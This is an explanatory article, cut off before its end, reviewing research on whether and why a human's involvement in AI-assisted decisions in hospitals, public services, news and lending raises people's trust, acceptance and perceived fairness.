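# Why a human's presence makes people trust AI decisions more

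## What does it mean to put a human into an AI decision?

Hospitals, banks, employers and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, such as which treatment a patient gets or who gets a loan or a job interview. The people these decisions are about, called decision subjects, tend to feel more comfortable with an AI decision when a human takes part in it, sometimes even when that human changes little. The EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and takes effect in stages, requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for hiring, law enforcement and health care.

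In *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, the psychologist Markus Langer and co-authors illustrate the question with two imaginary hospitals. Both are short of staff and rely on an AI tool called "DocBot" to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica leaves the plans entirely to DocBot. At BetterTogether, doctors review the plans and can change them. Which hospital would a patient trust more, and why?

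Most people would probably answer BetterTogether, but explaining why is harder. A patient might expect the doctor to catch DocBot's mistakes, notice what is unusual about the case, show some sympathy, explain the plan, change it if the patient objects, or take responsibility if it goes wrong. Any of these expectations can be false, depending on what the doctor at BetterTogether actually does. In-Mind points out that the doctor may have no authority to change DocBot's plan and may be as unable to explain it as the patient is.

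### From full human discretion to full automation

A human in the loop is a person who can influence individual decisions that an AI system helps to make. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines the phrase more broadly to include anyone involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm", whether or not that person has any effect. The definition is deliberately broad because laws regularly place people in automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. The narrower definition is more useful for studying trust because it excludes the doctor who must sign whatever DocBot produces, even though her patients may well think she is in the loop.

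Both definitions leave out a lot of people. Engineers chose DocBot's training data and managers bought the system, and Crootof and colleagues object that focusing on a single decision hides these people. In their example, an elevator has no human in the loop if its task is to move up and down, but has one if the task includes choosing the floor. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient from a designer who watches for declining performance over many patients and a compliance officer who can order retraining. Experiments on trust mostly concern people like the radiologist, whom the person affected by the decision might meet or at least picture.

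The human can have more or less power over the decision. Under advisory control, the AI recommends and a human evaluates and decides every case. Under supervisory control, the AI decides and a human monitors it and may step in. The term "supervisory control" comes from Thomas Sheridan's work in human factors, the study of how people operate technical systems. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) recounts that Sheridan had in mind an analogy with a boss and subordinate staff. In a symbolic role, the human is visible in the process but has no real influence on the outcome.

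*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents said which arrangement would be best for seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners.

| Arrangement | At a hospital with DocBot | Share choosing it, 2022 | Share choosing it, 2023 |
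|---|---|---|---|
| Full human discretion | The doctor writes the plan without DocBot | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Advisory control | DocBot proposes, the doctor decides | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Supervisory control | DocBot decides, the doctor checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Symbolic human role | The doctor hands over a plan she cannot change | no such option | no such option |
| Full automation | DocBot decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

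The survey does not match these categories perfectly. In the survey, supervisory control meant that a human "should always check the decision", which is stricter than a human who may step in. The later answers are also more than three years old. Still, about two thirds of the 2023 answers favoured some mixture of human and AI, and few people wanted the AI alone.

In practice, a human can have less control than an arrangement's place in the table suggests. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision, which makes this advisory control, but they frequently followed the tool's rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) under the heading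 of "quasi-automation", where a human formally decides but mostly passes on the machine's answer. The EDPS's example of a symbolic role is an external advisory group set up by the British exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. The group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

To be more than a symbol, the doctor at BetterTogether would have to meet two conditions that Gaube and colleagues name: enough understanding to recognise when something needs to change, and enough control to change it. Patients can rarely check either, which makes possible what legal scholars call skeuomorphic humanity, the appearance of human involvement in a process that a machine or fixed rules fully control. Writers on this subject sometimes say that the "mere presence" of a human raises trust. This is different from the social psychology finding of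 the same name, that people perform tasks differently when others are around.

### What the human is for

People who design or regulate these systems often don't say why they want a human there. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, and they don't regard the list as complete:

- Correction: the human fixes factual errors, bias, or advice that doesn't fit the case. A risk model may assume that blood transfusions are available, for example, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them.
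- Resilience: the human takes over, or stops the system, when it breaks down.
- Justification: the human gives reasons for the decision.
- Dignity: the human's involvement shows respect for the decision subject, who is then more than a bundle of data.
- Accountability: somebody is there to bear liability or blame.
- Standing in: the human is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works.
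- Friction: the human slows the process down.
- "Warm body": the human keeps a job.
- Interface: the human helps people to use the system, for instance by entering their symptoms or telling them the result.

One doctor can serve several of these purposes at once. Some of the purposes are not for the patient's benefit. The "warm body" purpose protects the doctor, and an organisation may want an accountable human mainly as someone to blame. Only some of the purposes directly concern accuracy. Patients see a doctor and have to guess the purpose, so a hospital that adds doctors to limit its own liability could gain trust from patients who think the doctors are there to catch errors.

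### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and fairness

Saying that a patient "trusts" BetterTogether could mean several things, and studies measure different ones. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most common definition, a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Here, that means being willing to rely on a decision-maker despite the possibility of harm. Mayer and Davis's later work on employees' trust in management separates this willingness from the risk-taking that may follow. A patient who is prepared to start DocBot's treatment already trusts DocBot before taking the risk of swallowing the first pill.

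Perceived trustworthiness is a belief about the other party, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into three parts. Ability is competence in the relevant domain, such as choosing the right drugs. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good, and a hospital that seems to care only about its costs would seem to lack it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, such as treating rich and poor patients alike. A human could affect the three differently. A patient who thinks DocBot is a better diagnostician than any doctor might believe that BetterTogether is less able than AutoMedica but more benevolent, and could end up trusting either one. Trust also depends on how readily the patient trusts anyone.

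Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) defines trust in an expert as a judgment that the advisor will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness. It also distinguishes trust in the expert, in the AI, and in the two as a team. If a study reports only that "trust" went up when a doctor joined DocBot, it may be unclear whether people thought any better of DocBot.

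Acceptance is willingness to have a procedure used, or to follow its result. Baumann and colleagues measured it by asking how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make a given decision, on a scale from "not acceptable at all" to "definitely acceptable". Trust can lead to acceptance, but a patient may also accept DocBot because the alternative is a six-month wait.

Research on fairness grew up in the study of workplaces, where the usual word is "justice". Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in a large meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), work with four kinds. Questionnaires ask about each separately. The items for the first two kinds below follow the examples in QIC-WD's *Organizational Justice*, a guide to workplace measures:

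- Distributive fairness is about the outcome, and whether people get what they should. Item: to what extent does the outcome reflect the effort you have put in?
- Procedural fairness is about the way of deciding, apart from its outcome: whether it is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to people's input. Item: to what extent were the procedures free of bias?
- Interpersonal fairness is about treatment. Item: did the decision-maker treat you with respect?
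- Informational fairness is about whether people get adequate information about the decision. Item: did the decision-maker explain the procedures thoroughly?

It is unclear how to ask a patient of AutoMedica the item about respect. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They describe an adapted version of interpersonal fairness in which an algorithm is fair if it avoids protected data and respects privacy, which is rather different from courtesy. They found that studies either used one simple question or borrowed scales designed for human decision-makers, and that nobody had validated a scale with several dimensions for algorithms. This may matter for comparisons between humans and machines, because a scale with items on respect and explanation could favour whichever option includes a person.

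### How researchers test the effect of a human

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read versions of a short description of a decision that differ in one respect. Half might read about AutoMedica and half about BetterTogether, and then everyone rates their trust from 1 to 7. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the group averages beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the description. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) uses a variant of this design in which participants evaluated the same investment report, but its stated source was either a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI or an AI under human supervision.

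A vignette can't show what people would do with their own health or money at stake, and some vignettes may understate the preference for humans. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but the preference faded when they merely evaluated the advice as bystanders. Readers of a vignette also fill in what it leaves out. They may assume that BetterTogether is better funded or more careful in general, and then the experiment measures the effect of that assumption along with the effect of the doctor.

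Conjoint experiments vary many features at once. A participant sees two hospitals side by side, each with a randomly chosen error rate, waiting time, cost and degree of human involvement, and picks one. After many such choices, the researcher compares how often people pick hospitals with and without a doctor. If, to use invented numbers, the figures were 58% and 42%, the average effect of the doctor would be 16 percentage points. Researchers can use this design to ask how much accuracy people would give up to have a human involved, which they can't learn from a simple vignette. But the 16 points are an average over the hospitals the researcher made up, not the share of people who want a doctor, and a minority with very strong feelings can produce much of the effect. The choices are also usually hypothetical, and researchers can't tell from them why people chose as they did.

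For reasons, researchers turn to mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a treatment works through an intermediate belief. Let $X$ be 1 for participants who read about BetterTogether and 0 for the rest, let $M$ be their belief that somebody will catch errors, and let $Y$ be their trust. The analysis fits two equations:

$M = i_1 + aX + e_1$

$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$

Here $a$ is the effect of the doctor on the belief, and $b$ is how much trust rises with each point of belief among people who read the same version. The $i$ terms are constants, and the $e$ terms are the variation the equations don't explain. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, the part of the doctor's effect on trust that comes through the belief, and $c'$ is the rest. Suppose the doctor raises the belief by 1 point, and trust is 0.4 points higher for each point of belief. The indirect effect is then 0.4. If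 trust rose by 0.6 points in total, the belief in error-catching would seem to account for two thirds of the rise.

We can only say "seem" because the researcher randomised the doctor's presence and not the participants' beliefs. Cheerful participants may give high ratings to everything, which inflates $b$. Others may trust BetterTogether first and, because of that trust, believe that its doctors catch errors. And when several beliefs rise together, such as beliefs in the doctor's empathy and accountability, the analysis may attribute the effect to whichever one the questionnaire measured better. A stronger test changes the belief directly, for example by telling some participants that the doctor cannot alter DocBot's plan, and checks whether the extra trust goes away.

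## How much does adding a human raise trust and acceptance?

Adding a human usually raises people's acceptance of an AI decision, but how much depends heavily on what researchers ask. They overwhelmingly prefer AI with a professional in charge to AI alone, but adding a human raises acceptance by only a few percentage points when people choose between systems that also differ in accuracy and price.

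Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment that varied only what people were told. In *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021), Aoki concluded that this assurance matters for public trust in AI. An assurance doesn't change how anybody makes the decision, so it could in principle raise trust even if the humans do very little.

### Public services and work

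Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, ran a vignette experiment in July 2021 with 3,930 members of a German panel that recruits at random from the population, which is rare in this field. Participants read about decisions by banks, employers, prisons and employment agencies, and the researchers randomly varied who decided. At the employment agency, for example, a computer program used data on a job seeker's past. In one version, an employee compared the data with those of other job seekers and decided whether to grant support. In another, the program made the comparison and gave a recommendation, and the employee made the final decision. In the third, the program decided automatically. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair".

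People rated a machine recommendation with a human decider about as fair as a mainly human decision, and full automation as less fair. By this measure, adding a human at the end has a large effect, since it closed the gap between full automation and the mainly human decision. That gap was widest for decisions about jobs and early release from prison. For decisions at banks, people rated the combination slightly fairer than the mainly human decision. Ratings of the procedures' acceptability followed almost the same pattern.

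The ordinary official was not a high standard of comparison, though. Across all the descriptions, participants chose the two lower ratings more often than the two higher ones. Every description also included a computer program, so Kern and colleagues did not measure how people would rate an official who works without one. About half of the variation that the descriptions did not explain came from differences between participants, some of whom rated nearly everything high or low.

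The evidence on trust is less clear than the evidence on fairness. In *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions* (2025), Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues asked 103 people to imagine using generative AI in 20 situations. In one of them, the participant opens a pastry shop and needs a logo. The high-involvement group read that they chose between several AI designs and then consulted a friend who is a graphic designer. The low-involvement group read that they immediately used the one logo the AI produced.

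More human involvement made participants feel more in control, which is called a sense of agency. Averaged over five domains, this rose from about 4.6 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, a fairly large difference. Trust in the AI rose only from about 3.2 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups also gave similar answers about how respectfully the AI would treat them and how much it would dehumanise them. The domain affected trust much more than human involvement did, and people trusted AI least in health regardless of how involved the human was.

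This is weak evidence that humans don't affect trust. The reported statistics imply that some comparisons used only about 50 people, too few to detect a modest difference. The human in these stories is also mostly the user, and nobody else is making a decision about that user. Finally, the trust questions were about the AI itself, and a user who asks a designer friend about a logo has good reason to trust the logo even though the AI is no better at design.

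### What is a human worth compared with accuracy and cost?

A process with more human involvement may also be slower, more expensive or less accurate. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used a conjoint experiment to weigh human involvement against other features. In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK compared pairs of AI-assisted systems for issuing permits. Everyone judged systems for work visas. About half then judged systems for parking permits that a council grants by location, which leaves officials little discretion. The others judged systems for parking permits that depend on need and caring responsibilities, which leaves officials much more discretion.

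The table shows how much each change altered the probability that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision 25% instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Accuracy of the algorithm 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
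| Cost of £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No possibility of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Four points is a small effect. Visa systems with a 75% human share won about 52% of their comparisons, and those with no human share won about 48%. In the same task, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 points. If every point of accuracy in that range counts equally, people would have given up roughly 5 points of accuracy to get the 75% human share.

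The parking results are less certain. The 3 points for permits with limited discretion and the 4 points for a 25% human share under wide discretion are barely distinguishable from chance. Horvath and colleagues interpret the last column as a wish to cap human involvement at 25%. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, a press release on the study, describes people as favouring AI where officials seem to have too much discretion. The results are weak support for that claim, because systems with a 75% human share did no worse than systems with none. People may have seen no benefit in wide discretion rather than disliked it. The press release's title also overstates the effect on perceived fairness, which rose slightly for visas and not detectably for parking.

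Horvath and colleagues also found that involving a human mostly didn't make people more forgiving of a bad system, though they had expected it to. People's objections to inaccurate or opaque algorithms stayed about the same when officials had a large share in the decision. The clearest exception was parking permits with limited discretion, where a 75% human share made the penalty for a £100 fee 7 points smaller.

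The experiment may understate the effect of adding a human. Even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, participants read that an administrator processed the application, so nobody judged a system without at least a symbolic human role. A 75% human share is also hard to picture, since it could mean that the official decides three cases out of four or has three quarters of the say in each. People might have cared more about a simpler arrangement, such as an official who checks every refusal.

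### Patients

The preference looks far stronger in medical surveys. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. In one question, they asked patients how they would want to get a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors.

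- From a doctor and AI together, with the doctor deciding: 72.9%
- From both together, with equal authority: 13.6%
- From a doctor alone: 6.6%
- From AI alone: 4.4%
- From both together, with the AI deciding: 2.5%

Almost 80% of patients wanted a doctor to have the last word, even though they were asked to assume that the doctor and the AI were equally accurate. They may have wanted both opinions because they thought two were better than one, but that wouldn't explain why the doctor should win when the two disagree. Either patients didn't believe the two were equally accurate, or they wanted something other than accuracy from the doctor.

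The exact percentages may not be representative, because the respondents were whoever filled in a questionnaire in a participating department, most often radiology. But most respondents in every region wanted AI and a doctor together, with the doctor deciding. The share ranged from 66.9% in Asia to 79.9% in Australia.

The 4.4% figure counts only patients who preferred a diagnosis from AI alone to every alternative, so it doesn't measure how many would accept one. When Busch and colleagues asked whether patients would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, with no doctor on offer, 42.9% agreed. Agreement was 50.4% among people in very good health and 26.0% among people in very poor health. This difference matters for vignette studies, because many of their participants are presumably healthy people imagining that they are ill.

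Other studies of patients point the same way. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, covers nine studies of whether patients prefer a doctor, an AI or both. Most patients wanted doctors who use AI as support, although some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate. In *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens*, from 2026, people rated their trust in a diagnosis from 1 (the best score) to 6. Doctors averaged 1.96 and AI 3.53. This gap of 1.57 points is very large, bigger than the standard deviation of either rating. But it compares a doctor with an AI, so we can't tell from it how much people would trust a doctor who relies on AI.

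Adding a human to AI may not raise trust to the level of a human working alone. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults. Participants trusted a doctor most, and were most willing to seek care, when the description stated that the doctor did not use AI. They trusted the doctor least when she used it "extensively". This seems to conflict with the survey by Busch and colleagues, in which hardly any hospital patients wanted a doctor without AI. Those patients saw all the options side by side, so they may have seen AI as a bonus on top of the doctor. Chen and Cui's participants saw only one doctor and may have wondered why she needed the help.

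American surveys from the autumn of 2026 report very different levels of comfort with AI in healthcare, but a preference for human oversight may underlie them all. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that Americans are generally open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but mostly don't want it to operate without human oversight. Yet 60% of respondents in the same survey would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in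 which patients were more open to AI decisions about their care than providers assume, and human oversight was what appealed to them most.

All of these questions include a human, but they differ in what the human seems to be doing. A provider who "relied on AI" sounds as if they have handed over the job, while "oversight" suggests that someone is still doing it. That could explain why a doctor's presence reassures people in one poll and leaves most of them uneasy in another, but this is only a guess because none of the surveys randomised the wording.

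### News

Surveys about journalism distinguish more clearly between a human who oversees AI and one who is in charge. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made by AI with a human in the loop, 43% with news led by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by humans.

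Adding a human overseer therefore gained 9 points, and putting the human in the lead gained another 22. Unlike hospital patients, news audiences were happiest with no AI at all, perhaps because they don't see what AI could add to an article, while a second opinion on an X-ray is obviously useful.

Many people also doubt that the overseer does much checking, so having one can't be very reassuring to them. Only 33% thought that journalists "always" or "often" check what an AI has written before they publish it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it.

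### Do people act on these preferences?

Nearly all of these answers are hypothetical. Horvath and colleagues' participants, for example, did not pay the £100.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* also describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring behaviour. Longoni and co-authors offered people a free diagnosis of their stress level. When a human clinician was to make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when a computer was to make it with the same stated accuracy. That drop of about a third suggests that people act on their preference for a human. But no version of the offer combined a computer with a clinician, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing the human, not of adding one.

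People don't always choose the decision-maker whose decisions they rate more highly. In a laboratory experiment on redistributive decisions, Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, found that more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Ratings alone would have suggested that people want a human. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that they don't fit simple accounts of "algorithm aversion", the idea that people generally avoid relying on algorithms.

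The Reuters Institute survey contains a similar puzzle. Among people who had come across AI-generated answers in a search engine, 50% said they trusted them and 28% rarely or never clicked through to the sources, even though no editor reads the answers before they appear. This seems at odds with the 12% who were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, but looking something up is a different task from following the news, and people explained their trust partly by how fast and convenient the answers were. Most vignettes leave out convenience. If it matters as much in hospitals and benefit offices, stated preferences will exaggerate how often people would insist on a human.

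### Has the preference weakened as AI has spread?

People may stop asking for a human once they are used to AI, and differences between people seem to support this. In the visa task, Horvath and colleagues found that people who preferred apps to dealing with officials cared little about the human share. Those who preferred officials chose systems with no human share 47% of the time and systems with a 75% human share 54% of the time. Among the patients Busch and colleagues surveyed, 91.4% of self-described AI experts would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 36.0% of those who had never heard of AI.

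But when researchers repeat a survey, the preference for humans doesn't fade. In the six countries of the Reuters Institute survey, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, while comfort with entirely human-made news rose by 4 points. In the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, more people wanted humans to decide without any AI in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, than in 2022. Perhaps the people who took to AI early always cared less about having humans involved, and using a chatbot doesn't make other people care less.

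Both comparisons cover short periods that end before 2026. The 2026 polls on health care used different questions, so they can't show a trend, but they give no sign that people have stopped wanting human oversight. Pasquini reports that in Pew's survey, 47% of Americans expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expected AI to improve it.

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide, and 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, an article on the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Those users chose a chatbot and can stop using it at any time, but a defendant or benefit claimant usually has no such choice. This difference may be why growing use of AI has done so little to reduce the demand for a human.

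## Does the human need real power over the decision?

Adding a human can mean anything from a doctor who decides every case to a clerk who signs whatever the machine produces. If people want a human because a human can change the outcome, this difference should matter to them a lot. They do seem to care whether the human has power, and they care even more whether the human uses it. But experiments have produced different results on how much people value a human who only supervises an AI, and in some, such a human made no difference.

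### Four degrees of power

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, ran an online experiment with 1,598 Americans. Each participant read about one decision-making procedure, applied to three problems: whether the police should search everyone in a small area of a city for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where an immigration authority should place a refugee. Each decision rested on a prediction, such as the applicant's chance of graduating. Participants rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

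In every version of the policing story, a senior officer first collects information on earlier assaults. The versions then differ:

- Human alone: the officer analyses the information, assesses the risk and decides whether to order searches.
- High involvement: an algorithm assesses the risk, but the officer always does a separate analysis as well and then decides.
- Low involvement: the officer has the same freedom to decide, but usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes does a separate analysis.
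- Machine: the algorithm decides whether to order searches, and the officer cannot override it.

The table shows the average fairness ratings.

| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

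Across the three problems, people rated high involvement as the fairest and the machine as the least fair. The small gap between a human alone and low involvement could easily be due to chance.

The procedure that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach call fully machine-based still includes a human. The officer gathers the information and runs the algorithm. In the other two stories, the school board or a case manager also interviews the person before the algorithm decides. So the procedure with the lowest score included a human whom participants knew to be powerless. Nobody rated a decision made without any human, so we can't tell whether the powerless officer made the procedure seem better or worse than an algorithm working alone. People might also rate a procedure higher if the human in it appears to have power, even if that human has none.

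Using power seems to matter more than having it. The officer has the same authority under low and high involvement, and the two differ only in how often the officer does a separate analysis. Going from low to high involvement added 0.36 points. Going from no authority to low involvement added only 0.20, and some of that may come from the officer's occasional analysis rather than the authority, because the two descriptions differ in both.

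On average, then, an officer who usually defers to an algorithm seemed about as fair as one who works without it. But this depends on what people already think of the human. In the policing story, they rated the officer alone no higher than the machine, so a deferential officer was compared with a low standard. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and other police abuses may have reduced people's trust in human officers. In school admissions, where people liked the purely human procedure much more, a board that usually followed the algorithm scored clearly lower than a board working alone. That may be because applicants expect a school to read their applications, or because a board of several people seems fairer than a single official.

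All of these differences are small. Over the three problems together, the largest is 0.56 points, between the machine and high involvement. That is a little over a third of a standard deviation, if the standard deviation is 1.55, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume when they calculate what their experiment could detect. The difference between the machine and low involvement is 0.20 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Even the machine scored above the midpoint of the scale.

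The participants may also have given higher fairness ratings than the general public would. They were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and most of them were men, under 35 and college-educated. Men, younger people and more educated people all tended to give higher ratings in this experiment. Participants wanted roughly the same procedures for their own case as for the general public, so imagining the decision being about themselves doesn't seem to have mattered much.

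### Do people expect the human to catch errors?

An obvious explanation is that people expect the human to catch the machine's mistakes. An officer without authority can't fix them, and one who rarely looks won't fix many, so this explanation correctly predicts the order of the three procedures that use an algorithm.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach could test part of the account because they also asked participants how accurate they expected each assessment to be. On a seven-point scale, high involvement averaged 5.2, low involvement 5.01, a human alone 4.90 and the machine 4.83. The last two are too close to tell apart. (Participants probably underestimated the machine, since statistical models usually beat humans at prediction.)

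A mediation analysis then compared both high involvement and the machine with a human working alone. Much of high involvement's advantage over the human came from people expecting it to be more accurate, and the rest was not clearly distinguishable from chance. But expected accuracy did not explain why people disliked the machine, since they expected it to be about as accurate as the human and still thought it less fair.

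High involvement beat the machine by 0.56 points. Of that, 0.31 points is its lead over a human alone, and expected accuracy explains much of this lead. The other 0.25 points is the lead of a human alone over the machine, which expected accuracy barely explains. So people would probably still object somewhat to an algorithm with an openly powerless human, even if they were sure it made no more mistakes than a person.

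Even the first part may not be about a human catching errors. People expected high involvement to be more accurate than a human alone, so they must have thought that the algorithm also helps the human. They may have more confidence in two analyses than in one. Their ratings would be the same whether they expected the officer to correct the algorithm or the algorithm to correct the officer.

Among people who expected the same accuracy, low human involvement seemed slightly less fair than a human deciding alone, though this result is borderline. Perhaps people disliked something about an officer leaving most of the work to an algorithm, but credited the procedure with being a bit more accurate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

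Interviews provide more direct evidence that people think about errors. In 2023, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers for *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025). They discussed an AI system for finding illegal holiday rentals, modelled on one that Amsterdam had proposed. The interviewers didn't ask directly about the decision-maker's ability, but eight people described civil servants as able to correct the AI's errors. One of them mentioned that databases can be out of date and said, "There has to be someone checking." Only three were interested in the humans who had shaped the system earlier, for example by defining its training data. Most people seem to think that catching errors is a job for somebody who looks at the individual case.

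### One experiment with no effect and one with a large effect

If people want somebody to catch errors, they should like a system in which a human takes over when the AI's confidence is low. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 267 participants. Everyone read about Kim, who applied for a bank loan and was rejected by email a few hours later. In one version, an AI system made all the loan decisions. In the other, the AI decided when its confidence was high, and a human made the final decision when it was low.

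The human made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was. This could mean that the human had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one, so Yurrita and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 7.4 times as likely if the human had no effect as if the human had one, which counts as moderate evidence for no effect. Participants did react to other features of the procedure. For example, being able to appeal made it seem considerably fairer.

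Human oversight may even have done some harm. Participants who read about it rated the procedure as slightly less consistent and slightly less free of bias. Both results are plausible, because a human looks at only some applications, and 39 participants wrote that using AI helps remove human biases. But the researchers had not predicted these results and found them while exploring many comparisons, so they could be due to chance.

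In their written comments, 75 participants still asked for more human involvement, whichever version they had read. One wrote that "each application should be reviewed by a human, not just the ones" the AI had doubts about. That person seems to have objected to how little the human did.

Participants also never learned from the story whether the AI had been confident about Kim. Anyone who assumed it had been would conclude that no human had looked at Kim's application, so for them the same thing happened to Kim in both versions.

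The 2025 study of holiday rentals, by a team with several of the same members, produced a very different result. After the interviews, Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment, preregistered in December 2023, with 223 people. In one version, an AI system evaluated reports about possible illegal rentals, and the city sent warnings to owners based on its output. In the other, the AI only flagged suspicious properties, and a civil servant then evaluated its output and decided whether to send a warning.

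Participants who read about the civil servant rated the decision-maker much higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. The civil servant's presence accounted for 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 18% in benevolence and 24% in integrity. The researchers had not predicted the effect on integrity. In the loan experiment, the human accounted for less than 1% of the variation in procedural fairness. The civil servant also raised ratings of overall fairness by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, more than twice the largest difference Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found.

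### Supervising the AI or taking its advice

Yurrita and colleagues think the two experiments' results may differ because the civil servant had more control than the bank employee. The civil servant made every decision with advice from the AI, which is advisory control. The bank employee stepped in only when the AI was unsure, which is a form of supervisory control. People may see advisory control as a more effective kind of human involvement.

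If people think of decisions as either human or non-human, they probably go by who makes the final decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggested this two-way split to explain the loan study, where participants may have thought of the whole procedure as non-human because the AI made the first assessment. But the AI also made the first assessment in the holiday rental experiment, and the civil servant still had a large effect.

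Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide the best support for the distinction between advisory and supervisory control, because they tested something close to both in one experiment with the same questions. High involvement is advisory control, while low involvement resembles supervisory control, since the algorithm's assessment usually settles the matter and the officer only sometimes looks into it. High involvement scored 0.56 points higher than the machine, and low involvement scored 0.20 points higher. Similarly, in surveys, more Swiss adults chose advisory than supervisory control, and most hospital patients wanted a doctor to make the final decision.

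An older experiment fits less well. For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu told Mechanical Turk workers in early 2019 about an algorithm that awards the site's "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Some read that the algorithm made the final decision, and others that staff then considered its decision "on a case-by-case basis". Each worker was then told that they had passed or failed, supposedly because of the algorithm but in fact at random. The experiment is unusual because the 579 people in the analysis had reason to believe that the decision was about them.

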